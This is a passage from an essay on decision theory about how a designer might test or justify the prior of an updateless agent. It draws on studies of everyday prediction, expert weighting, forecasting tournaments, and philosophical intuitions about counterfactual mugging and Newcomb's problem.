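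The best guess depends on the shape of the prior. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so the best guess of a man's life span is about 75 if he is 18 or 39, and only slightly more than his present age if he is 96. Most films earn modest amounts and a few earn enormous ones, so the best guess of a film's total takings is a fixed multiple of its takings so far, about 1.5. A film that has made $40 million should make about $60 million in total, and one that has made $6 million about $9 million. For members of the US House of Representatives, the best guess of total time served is the time served so far plus a fixed number of years.

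No single rule works for all of these quantities. If we multiplied ages by 1.5, we would expect a girl of 10 to die at 15 and her grandfather of 75 to live to 112. Some earlier researchers proposed one uninformative prior for every subject, under which the best guess is always twice the present value, so we would expect a man of 61 to live to 122.

The students did much better than this. Their median predictions were indistinguishable from the best ones for life spans, the takings and running times of films, the lengths of poems and the terms of representatives. They were also close for the baking times of cakes, even though no simple formula describes the pattern of real times.

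Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors from records such as the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems, rather than adjusting the model to fit the students' answers. This matters because a researcher with enough freedom to choose the prior can make almost any set of answers look optimal. Griffiths et al. (2012) accepted that claims of optimality need strong constraints, and described the 2006 study as one of the rare cases where a model of this kind supports such a claim about a specific task. Marcus and Davis (2013), discussing a series of such studies, raised the much larger question of whether the human mind is close to optimal at inference in general.

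The students did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. Their predictions had the right form, a fixed number of years added to the reign so far, but the number was too large. Based on the real records, they should have added about 6.5 years. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 undergraduates how long a typical pharaoh ruled, and the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. A prior based on that answer adds about 12.4 years, which closely matched the original students' predictions. For a pharaoh who had already ruled for 11 years, it predicts a total reign of about 23 years, compared with 17 or 18 based on the real records. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students may have reasoned from modern monarchs and not allowed enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians.

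A prior predictive check might have revealed the error. If the 126 reigns in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's records had followed the students' prior, about three of the pharaohs would have ruled for more than a century, which would probably have surprised the students themselves.

Two of the questions produced no usable score. Asked how long a marriage would last, 52% of the students answered "forever", so there was no median to compare. Predictions of time spent on hold for a telephone booking could not be scored because researchers disagree about how real waiting times are distributed. Griffiths and Tenenbaum worked backwards from the students' answers and found that the best fit was a prior under which the total wait is typically about a third longer than the wait so far. This prior shows what the students expected and agrees with some recent theories of queues, but it cannot confirm that they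 were right, because inferring real waiting times from their answers assumes that their predictions are close to optimal. Estimating the frequency of strategic situations from human expectations requires a similar assumption.

### What a median can hide

The results are medians of many students' predictions. Since each student saw only one starting value for each topic, the study could not show whether any individual had an accurate prior. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, objected that the group's medians may be accurate even if individuals' priors are not. They argued that people who each drew on just two remembered examples could have produced the same medians.

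This could happen even if each student knew the life span of just one man, picked at random, and gave it as the prediction for a man of 18. Half of the answers would tend to fall above 75 and half below, so the median would be close to 75, the full model's prediction. But half of the students would be wrong about the typical life span by nearly 11 years or more. About 40 students answered for each age, enough for the median to fall within a few years of 75 most of the time.

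Francis Galton found in 1907 that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox was much closer to the true weight than the typical guess (Vul, 2008). A crowd's average is more accurate than its members as long as some of each person's error is independent of everyone else's. Errors that people share do not cancel, so when Griffiths and Tenenbaum analysed 191 answers about pharaohs, the median was still too high because the students tended to err in the same direction.

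Whether the agent pays can depend on whose prior the selector gets. Suppose five designers estimate the probability that the predictor who wants $100 is honest, and answer 2%, 4%, 12%, 25% and 40%. Paying is worthwhile above 10%, so an agent built on the median of 12% would pay, but two of the five designers would have built one that refuses if they had worked alone. If all five have the same mistaken idea of what predictors are like, the median will be mistaken too.

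### Weighting experts by their record

A median treats everyone alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a method that gives more weight to people who do well on questions with known answers. He calls it the classical model. It has had serious practical use: Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key part of decision-making during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. The analyst proceeds as follows:

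1. Ask each expert about the quantities of interest, and also about some calibration questions from the same field. The experts do not know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or will find them out. For each quantity, the expert typically gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.
2. Score each expert's statistical accuracy by comparing how often the true values fell in each range with how often they should have. Roughly, the score is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right.
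3. Score how informative each expert is. Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a certain threshold get no weight, and the analyst sets the threshold where the combined judgement scores best.
5. Average the experts' probabilities for the quantities of interest, using these weights.

Statistical accuracy can differ enormously between experts. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities and the ranges are right, each true value has a 10% chance of falling outside its range. Two or more will fall outside about 26% of the time, but seven or more only about once in 110,000 times. An expert with seven misses therefore gets almost no weight, however precise the answers were.

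Suppose that three experts also estimate the probability that the predictor is honest, with these invented scores:

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Probability of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 71% | 5% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 29% | 20% |
| C | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0003 | 0% | 40% |

With equal weights, the probability of honesty is about 21.7%, and paying is worth $58. With Cooke's weights, it is about 9.3%, and paying loses $3.57 on average. The choice of weights therefore determines whether to pay, and Cooke's weights depend entirely on the experts' answers to other questions.

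In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015. Each study had a panel of 4 to 21 experts and asked 7 to 17 calibration questions. The experts often judged their own uncertainty poorly, and fewer than a third were statistically accurate. On a typical panel, the best expert's statistical accuracy was hundreds of thousands of times that of the worst.

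When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same questions that had produced them, weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence, since the weights had been chosen to fit those answers. A proper test would use the quantities of interest, but nobody can observe these, which is why people consult experts about them. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every such split. Weighting by performance did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favorable would be about 0.001.

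Performance weights had a much smaller advantage over equal weights on new questions. On average, they scored 3.36 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set them, but 1.44 times as high on the others. The ratio also varied between studies, from less than one half to more than seven.

On new questions, performance weighting was about 75% as statistically accurate as equal weighting, but its answers were twice as informative. The product of these ratios, 1.5, is close to the method's overall advantage, so it won mostly by giving narrower ranges. Trading accuracy for narrower ranges may suit someone who can revise a range later, but it is riskier for a selector.

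Cooke invented the method, and some tests by other researchers have been less favorable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 earlier studies, too few to rule out chance, and Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in another. These researchers removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested them on the missing question. Colson and Cooke reply that this procedure is biased against performance weights. For example, if one expert says a coin will land heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and the record has as many heads as tails, the two deserve equal weight and the combined probability of heads is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the expert who said 80% gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined probability of the missing tail falls to 32%. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so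 the test always gives too much weight to the expert who was wrong about the missing toss. The objection seems sound, but it does not remove the large differences between individual studies.

### Forecasts over several years

Calibration questions help only if people who do well on them also do well on the questions that matter. Forecasting tournaments offer another way to test this, since organisers can ask the same people about near and distant events. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, labelled about the top 2% of more than 3,000 volunteers "superforecasters". This is an extreme version of Cooke's weighting in which everyone else gets a weight of zero.

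In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, in some cases as far ahead as 2100. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute released in September 2025, scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The horizon is about three years, which is much longer than in most tests but very short compared with the forecasts for 2100.

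Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extrapolating the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

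Forecasters made large errors in both directions. They underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. A forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 on that event, close to the worst possible. Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

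The institute also compared the forecasters' accuracy with their views on the risk of human extinction and similar disasters by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views, so their records so far help little in choosing between those views. The accurate forecasters may still be right about these distant risks, since the outcomes are not yet known.

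There is other evidence against relying on short-range results. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the forecasts of both markets and language models generally became more accurate as the event approached and more information came in. Good Judgment, a forecasting company with an interest in the comparison, complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions on one prominent forecasting test are mostly those with the shortest horizons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that applying track records to long-range questions "remains an open problem".

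The same review describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, in which both AI researchers and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on tests such as a set of mathematics problems. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Feedback can correct a human prior, though not always quickly. An updateless agent that chose its policy in the first year would benefit from the feedback only if the policy already included a response to it.

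### Accurate beliefs and good policies

These tests are most useful to a selector when its policy depends on something people have often encountered. Most adults have seen many promises kept and broken, and have some idea of how well strangers can judge their character. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's results suggest that a crowd's expectations about such things could be quite accurate, though participants in their study didn't estimate these particular things.

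Predictors that read an agent's program are unfamiliar to most people, as pharaohs' reigns are. People may therefore reason from familiar cases and get the general pattern right but the numbers wrong. The students' prior made reigns about 1.9 times too long. If people overestimated the probability that a predictor is honest by the same factor, anyone who put it between 10% and 19% would pay when refusing was better.

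A more accurate prior can lead to a worse policy. Suppose 12% of the predictors an agent meets are honest. A designer who estimates 9% has an expected Brier score of 0.1065, and one who estimates 30% has an expected score of 0.138. The first estimate is more accurate, but it is below the 10% threshold for paying, so her agent refuses. The other designer's agent pays and gains an average of $10 per encounter. A prior that was exactly right about everything relevant would lead to the policy with the best average payoff, but one that is merely closer to the truth may not. The Brier score penalizes errors of the same size equally, regardless of whether they change the decision, so the two policies' payoffs have to be compared directly to reveal the difference.

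Accuracy also doesn't settle whether an agent should be updateless. Suppose two agents give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and have the same accurate beliefs about the predictor, but one pays after seeing heads and the other refuses. Their forecasts before the toss get identical scores, so testing those forecasts can't show which agent has the better way of deciding.

With logical uncertainty, the usual score can favor the wrong prior. Suppose a tester is choosing the day from which an agent takes its logical inductor's prices. The tester checks the prices for "this digit of pi is even" on a large set of digits, half of them even. Suppose also that the price is the same for every digit until the inductor has calculated them all.

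| Day | Price | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | In the mugging, if the digit is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very early | 95% | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.4525 | Refuses |
| Intermediate | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Pays |
| Late | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Refuses |

A tester who picked the lowest Brier score would choose the late day, and the agent would refuse to pay. Calibration error alone is more helpful because it rules out the very early day, but it does not distinguish the intermediate day from the late one. To choose between those two, the tester has to know that the agent should not use these digits, even though the late prices would be better for most of mathematics.

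People's forecasting scores are poor evidence of how well they can tell which facts a plan should ignore. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's students, Cooke's experts and the tournament's forecasters all did best by using everything they knew, and none of them had to decide what to leave out.

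## What intuitions about cases can and cannot justify

A good forecasting record does not show which facts to ignore when making a plan. Demski suggested to Ngo that one could ask people directly, but the value of their answers depends on what their intuitions are meant to establish. Suppose a woman hears the rules of counterfactual mugging and says she would refuse to pay. She may mean that strangers with stories like this are usually frauds. That is a forecast, and a record of such strangers could prove it wrong. She may instead mean that she does not care how rich she would have been if the coin had landed tails. That is a statement of what she values. She could be confused about it, but no record of past muggings would refute it. Or she may be offering her intuition as evidence that paying is irrational whatever one values, and that any theory that recommends it must therefore be false.

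People rarely say which of these they mean, and the same reluctance to pay could express any of them. But each needs a different kind of support. How much trust a forecast deserves depends on the forecaster's record on similar questions. A statement of values only has to be one the person still endorses after reflection. It is much less clear what could support an intuition about rationality, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check it against.

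### Two ways to get it wrong

Demski replied to Ngo that an AI system that is too updateless may give up control to entities we do not think of as existing, while one that is too updateful may miss out on cooperation with agents in other universes.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives an example of the first error. The agent's prior allows for a world run by lizards, who value updateful behavior for its own sake and reward any agent whose policy is updateful elsewhere. Suppose the reward is $1,000,000 and the agent gives Lizard World a probability of *L*. The policy of paying in muggings on Earth is worth $450(1 − *L*), and the policy of refusing is worth $1,000,000*L*. The agent should refuse if *L* is above about 0.045%, or one in 2,200. It will keep refusing after it learns that it is on Earth, because it chose its policy before it knew this.

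An updateful agent can also be led astray by an imagined reward. One reader described an agent that never eats apples because it expects a god to reward it for this after death. Demski replied that an updateless agent has this problem too, along with the lizards, which he thought harder to solve. Another reader suggested that worlds that punish updateful behavior might cancel out the lizards. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that everything would cancel. He still expected that, with a broad prior, imagined worlds would in many situations influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world.

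The intuition that we can ignore the lizards is partly a forecast, since most people would give Lizard World a probability far below one in 2,200. But suppose 1% was a reasonable prior, and the agent has since discovered that it is on Earth. Someone who accepts that prior and still wants the agent to ignore the lizards thinks it should not make sacrifices for a world that turned out not to be real, which sounds more like a value than a forecast. The same view would count against paying in the ordinary mugging, because after heads, the world where the coin landed tails is no more real than Lizard World. So anyone who wants the agent to pay the predictor but ignore the lizards needs a relevant difference between the two cases, and the obvious candidate is the low prior probability of Lizard World.

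The other half of Demski's reply concerns superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike will choose alike, so each should choose what would be best if they all chose it. Suppose an agent can give up $1 so that a similar agent in another universe gains $3, and the other agent has the same choice. They can never communicate. If giving raises the first agent's probability that the other will give by *d*, evidential decision theory values giving at

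$3*d* − $1,

which is positive when *d* is above one third. Causal decision theory values it at −$1 whatever *d* is, because nothing the agent does can reach the other universe.

A forecast could give a value for *d*, although nobody could check the forecast. But the agent must also decide whether *d* is relevant, which no forecast can settle. The claim that an agent misses out by refusing therefore relies on an intuition about rationality, at least if the agent cares only about its own money. If it cared equally about the other agent's money, giving would be worth at least $2 on either theory, even if *d* were zero. So Demski's worry about imaginary entities can rest largely on the human prior and human values, while his worry about lost cooperation also requires a position on a disputed question in decision theory.

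### Adjusting principles to fit cases

Many philosophers try to settle such disputes by what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with some general principles and some judgements about particular cases. When these conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until the principles and judgements fit together.

Someone might accept the principle that an agent should keep to the plan that was best by its prior, and judge that it should pay in a single counterfactual mugging. Her principle and her judgment agree until she considers a version in which the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 on the same coin toss. The principle requires her to keep paying forever, but it seems foolish to still be paying after a few years. She could decide that it isn't foolish after all, or amend the principle.

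*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* includes an amendment of this sort, called eventual learning. At time *t*, the agent uses the beliefs it had at an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f* grows without limit. Suppose *t* is measured in weeks, *f* is log *t* in base 2, and the agent learns in week 10 that it is on the losing side of the toss. It will stop paying in week 1,024, when *f*(*t*) reaches 10, after 1,014 payments totaling $101,400. If *f* is instead the square root of *t*, it will stop in week 100 after paying $9,000.

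Both versions satisfy the judgement that the agent should not pay for ever. Few people have an intuition about whether it should make 90 payments or 1,014, so the method barely narrows the choice of *f*. Demski used that judgement mainly to show that an updateless agent can easily refuse to learn, and did not claim that rationality requires eventual learning.

Not everyone shared the judgement that prompted the amendment. One of Demski's readers was happy to pay for 50 years because the other side of the toss would have brought in so much more. Another saw little difference between the weekly request and a single mugging with a recurring payment. A third would keep paying if the predictor used a coin, however often it asked, but was inclined never to pay if it used a digit of pi, because a different digit might conflict with other things we know. Demski concluded that the example persuades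 only people who already have the intuition, and that Lizard World is the better argument.

### Reasons and verdicts

Anthony DiGiovanni has a more general objection to decision theorists who choose a theory because it gives the answers they already wanted. He compares them to a clever friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino without working out the odds. The friend says that playing just seemed right, and that he therefore gives a higher probability to the results in which he wins. This is backwards, because he should have used the probabilities to decide whether to play.

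A verdict intuition is a direct judgement about what to choose in a described case. DiGiovanni argues that to say one should choose an option is just to say that there are decisive reasons for choosing it. If the verdict justifies anything, the justification must come from those reasons. Someone who also counts the verdict as a separate consideration counts those reasons twice.

DiGiovanni objects to reflective equilibrium if verdicts and principles are supposed to justify each other, but he doesn't object to using verdicts to discover reasons. In one example, a stranger whose honesty is beyond doubt asks for $5,000 that you would otherwise give to a malaria charity. The stranger will then roll a die with a trillion sides and, if a particular number comes up, turn the universe into a utopia. Most people feel that they should refuse. A decision theorist could accommodate this by putting an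 upper limit on how good any outcome can be. DiGiovanni asks us to judge the limit itself by considering whether a utopia really is less than a trillion times as good as what the donation would do. Believing that it is would give us a reason to refuse, but if we don't believe it, we should not adopt the limit merely because it gives the answer we like.

He applies the same test to two cases on which the main decision theories disagree. In Smoking Lesion, smoking is harmless, but people with a certain lesion are more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. DiGiovanni feels that you should smoke if you enjoy it, since refraining would give you evidence of good health without making you healthier. In the second case, you play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, and he feels that you should cooperate because your copy will do whatever you do. But your choice does not physically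 cause the copy's choice either, so this verdict seems to depend on the kind of reason he rejected in the first case.

One theory avoids the conflict by saying that you are your decision algorithm, so when you choose for yourself, you also choose for your copy. DiGiovanni is wary of accepting this claim on the grounds that it fits both verdicts. Whether a person is an algorithm is a question about people, and he thinks we should answer it before using the answer to decide how to play the game.

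In the mugging, DiGiovanni's method would replace the question "Would you pay?" with questions about the possible reasons. You might pay because you would have promised to if someone had asked you before the toss, or refuse because paying now helps nobody. He allows that a reason can be vague, and gives as an example that it seems irrational to conflict with one's earlier self. But he points out that people can make commitments when their present beliefs and values favor doing so, without changing their theory of choice. On that view, the value of promising to pay gives you a reason to promise when you can, but whether you should pay if you never had the chance to promise is a separate question.

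Verdicts might still be useful as forecasts. A strong feeling that we should cooperate could be a sign of good reasons we have not yet put into words, much as an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is ill before identifying the symptoms. We trust the doctor because she has often learned afterwards whether she was right. DiGiovanni says he would take well-designed studies of such a track record seriously, but he has not seen anyone cite one for verdicts in decision theory. Cooke's method of weighting experts has the same problem, because it needs calibration questions with known answers.

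A defender of verdicts about cases can reply that reasons rest on intuition too. DiGiovanni finds it compelling that you should prefer one act to another if it would certainly have better consequences, and he has no track record for that judgement either. He answers that it doesn't need one, because he is stating what he accepts, not making a prediction. That is fair, but it makes intuitions about reasons resemble statements of values. If two people still accept different reasons after careful thought, his method would show them what they disagree about, but it may leave them with different theories and no way to decide between them.

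### What a decision theory is for

In 2026, Demski suggested that such disagreements may also arise because people want different things from a decision theory. Some may want advice for someone who has particular beliefs and must choose now. Others may want to design an agent and need to know which decision procedure would do best. Others may be what Demski calls naturalists, who study agents as they find them and try to explain what makes many separate decisions the work of one agent.

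An adviser and a designer can give different answers in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $100 in the small box even on finding the large one empty. Once the agent sees that the large box is empty, an adviser will say to take the $100, since the alternative is nothing. A designer will prefer a procedure that leaves the $100, because an agent that follows it will find $1,000,000 in the large box if the predictor is accurate.

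Demski resists the conclusion that the adviser and the designer are both right about different questions, because the designer can see that some problems are defective. In Smoking Lesion, an agent that follows causal decision theory will smoke. If it knows this about itself, it can no longer learn from its choice whether it has the lesion, so it cannot believe that the statistics for people in general apply to it. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs that the problem gives the agent match what happens when the agent follows that procedure. He thinks it is unfair to criticize a procedure for its choice in a problem that is not calibrated for it, even if we have a strong intuition about that choice.

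This gives a principled way to set aside some verdicts, but it does not settle the dispute about updatelessness. Demski considered two definitions of calibration. The first lets a predictor imagine the agent making an observation that the agent never really makes, and updateless agents do well on the problems this definition allows. The second requires the agent to have accurate beliefs even inside the predictor's imagination, so the agent must take into account that it may be imaginary. This definition favors updateful agents. Demski prefers the first because it seems more general, but he thinks both capture something meaningful.

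The designer also has to provide the prior. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's current beliefs, and causal decision theory needs those plus some information about causes. An updateless agent needs to know what it would have believed earlier, which a description of its present situation does not include. Demski considers this requirement a real drawback of the updateless approach, and says its supporters still have to explain what the prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should contain.

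Demski's naturalist account changes the role of intuition. He thinks good advice should keep an agent's decisions from working against one another, just as the parts of an animal mostly work together. But whether decisions work against one another depends on what the agent cares about. An agent may refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging because it wants money in the real world, and which world is real depends on the coin. Demski treats the result of the toss as part of this agent's uncertainty about its own values. An agent that treated every fact this way would be fully updateful, while one with no doubts about its values would be fully updateless.

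The account is not fully worked out, but if it is right, an intuition about what to be updateless about can be a statement of values, and respecting it would require no claim about what is rational for everyone. A designer could ask people which possible worlds they still care about after learning that those worlds are not real. Their answers would not help estimate the probability that a predictor is honest, which would still require forecasting.

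### A consistent prior can still be absurd

Some decision theorists would say that a prior needs no further support as long as it is consistent. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, she behaves as though she had a single set of probabilities and maximized expected value. Many economists consider such a person rational, whatever her probabilities are.

*Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates correctly and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his talent. He is deluded, even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

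A student who is 100% sure that he is brilliant will stay 100% sure however many exams he fails. A student who starts out 99.9% sure can change his mind quickly. Suppose that failing an exam is 100 times as likely for an ordinary student as for a brilliant one, and that the exams are independent. He would then be about 91% sure after one failure and 9% sure after two.

People who defend consistency as the only standard of rationality often compare beliefs to tastes. Gilboa and colleagues reply that rationality does not require anyone to like or dislike the smell of tobacco, but it rules out the belief that smoking has no bad effects on health. Evidence also supports the intuition that the student is irrational, since his exam results count heavily against what he believes. We have much less evidence when we call a prior about predictors absurd.

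Gilboa and colleagues also explain why a person cannot use evidence to choose her earliest prior. Many economists describe uncertainty in terms of states that specify everything relevant, including what the person will learn and how. Her prior assigns probabilities to these states, so it has to represent what she believed before she learned anything. Any information that might have helped her choose it is already part of the states, and can justify only her later beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues accept priors for smaller problems, especially when people have met similar ones before. Where information is scarce, they think a rational person need not have a single prior. An updateless agent would then have no unique best plan.

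An agent can consistently doubt its prior and want to defer to something better, although it still needs a way to recognise what is better. A Bayesian might object that the agent must trust its prior because, judged by that prior, no other set of beliefs is more accurate. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski has an imaginary critic make this argument and replies that it holds only for alternatives that the agent can write out in full. Alice can expect Bob's beliefs to be more accurate than hers if he has seen more of the evidence, even though she does not know what he believes. She can expect the same of her own later beliefs.

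### Regret as a test

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which Itzhak Gilboa calls a person's behavior irrational if, after someone has explained the analysis of her choices to her, she would have liked to choose differently or would do so in similar cases in future. On this view, an axiom binds only those people who would regret breaking it once they understood it. The criterion is empirical, because we can explain the axiom to people and see how they react.

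The usual example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and one of them is drawn at random.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C, which Savage's independence axiom forbids. A and B give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, so under the axiom those tickets should not affect the choice between them. The same goes for C and D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

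Savage at first made the choices the axiom forbids, and later decided that he had been wrong. He compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small until the man realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. He then sees that adding it would be a mistake. By Gilboa's criterion, the axiom was binding on Savage but would not be binding on Allais, who defended the choices after hearing the argument.

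Hammond applies regret to consequences instead of axioms. He means regret that a person could have foreseen, as with the car radio, and not disappointment at bad luck. He proves that if a person's behavior in every finite decision tree can be explained as avoiding consequences she would regret in this way, her preferences must satisfy the independence axiom, among others. She therefore cannot escape the axiom simply by not minding that she breaks it, though she could still reject Hammond's framework, in which only consequences matter. His trees also attach a fixed consequence to each final branch. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent receives on tails depends on what it would have done on heads, so a standard tree cannot represent the game without changes.

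Gilboa's criterion is easier to apply to the mugging, but the answer may depend on when we ask. Before the toss, a woman who intends to refuse learns that her policy gives up an expected $450, and she may want to change it. After the coin lands heads, she may be glad she kept her $100. A woman who paid may regard the loss as bad luck, or she may regret handing over money when she already knew the result. Gilboa's mention of similar future cases helps a little because it directs attention to the policy, but a person whose feelings change after the toss cannot use it to decide which feelings to trust.

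### Do people correct themselves?

Experiments on the independence axiom have given different impressions of how people respond to argument. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave students choices like Allais's and then showed them a written argument against the position they had taken. Few changed their minds, and breaking the axiom remained common. In a second experiment, students read the arguments for and against the axiom before they chose, and many still broke it. Students who broke the axiom even after reading the arguments against doing so were not irrational by Gilboa's criterion.

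Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, presented several axioms as rules for choosing between lotteries and asked participants which ones they wanted their choices to follow, with money at stake. Most participants wanted to follow most of the rules. To check that participants were not just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered rules that contradicted the axioms, and these were much less popular. The participants then chose between lotteries and often broke rules they had accepted. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out a conflict and let them reconsider, participants revised their choices more often than they gave up the rule.

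Participants in the two studies faced different tasks. Slovic and Tversky's students had not endorsed a rule beforehand. They saw the cases for and against following the axiom, and could find either convincing. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed the rule, so when they changed a lottery choice, they were also making it consistent with that rule. People also find a rule easier to like in the abstract than when it conflicts with an attractive option. Some axioms in the later study, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, are less controversial than independence. Allais's original problem also involves millions of imaginary dollars, while participants in the later study could win modest real prizes.

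So the results do not necessarily conflict. People may want to follow an axiom when they first meet it as a general rule, but not when they first meet an apparent counterexample. This is a difficulty for Gilboa's criterion, because what is rational for a person could then depend on the order in which someone explains things to them. It is also a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, since two people with the same initial intuitions might settle on different principles if they considered the cases in different orders.

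Neither experiment concerned updatelessness. A similar study could ask people whether they agree that one should keep to the plan one would have made beforehand, and that one should never give up money for nothing. Many would probably accept both rules. The experimenter could then present the mugging, vary the order, and record which rule people abandon. If most people abandoned the same rule whatever the order, a designer would know much more about what human intuitions support.

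### When experts disagree

Decision theorists have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969, so both sides should have had time to hear the main arguments. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, and 31% favored taking only the closed one. The rest were undecided, did not know the problem well enough or gave some other answer.

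If only one of these options is rational, at most 39 of every 70 philosophers who took a side (about 56%) chose correctly. A tester who knew nothing else about a philosopher should therefore put little trust in their verdict on this problem. The problem may still have a correct answer, since experts can disagree about a question that has one, and some of these philosophers may have excellent reasons for their choice. The figures measure only how often people reach each conclusion, so one still has to look at the arguments.

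Some of the disagreement may come from the different purposes that Demski described. Someone who takes both boxes may be thinking about what to do once the predictor has acted, while someone who takes one may be thinking about what sort of agent to be. If so, some of the 39% and some of the 31% could each be right about the question they had in mind. The survey does not show which respondents were answering different questions and which disagreed about the same one.

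Agreement would not settle the matter either. The philosopher Joshua Knobe has concluded that philosophical intuitions are remarkably similar across demographic groups, with some exceptions. *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* is a reply to his argument. Even if Knobe is right, people everywhere could share a mistake, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum's students did about the pharaohs. If everyone refused to pay in the mugging, they might just be misapplying a sensible rule about ordinary strangers to the predictor.

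## When testing changes the prior or the other players

Asking more people will not correct a mistake they all share. An agent could instead keep comparing its prior with what happens, and replace the prior when the two disagree. But this is learning, and an updateless agent gets its advantage by acting as though it had not learned certain things. Tests of a prior about other people have a further weakness, because those people may have run the same tests.

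### A test is also an update

Suppose an agent tests its belief that the predictor's coin is fair. The only toss it has seen is the current one, which landed heads, so it adopts the prior that best fits that toss and becomes certain of heads. It then refuses to pay. A predictor that foresees this gives it nothing on tails, so the agent loses a policy worth $450, as it would have by updating in the ordinary way.

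The agent does better to examine other tosses. If about half of the predictor's last 1,000 tosses landed heads, that supports a prior of 50%, and the count does not depend on how the present toss landed. The agent can likewise check the parity of 1,000 other digits of pi, but not of the digit that decides the mugging. A test is safe if its result does not depend on the fact that the plan should ignore.

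This is easy to check for one known coin. It is much harder for an agent that does not know which muggings it will meet because, by Soto's argument, there is no general rule for deciding which facts to keep out of the test. Sometimes the agent should exclude even old tosses. For example, when the predictor averages over every set of demonstration tosses the agent might have seen, an agent that revises its view of the coin after 20 heads loses more than it saves.

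A designer can avoid much of this by testing before the agent exists. She can study thousands of predictors, choose the prior, and then build an agent that has never had another prior and so has no earlier plan to break. But she too must keep certain facts out of the prior. If she computes the digit of pi and writes the answer into it, her agent will refuse to pay from the start.

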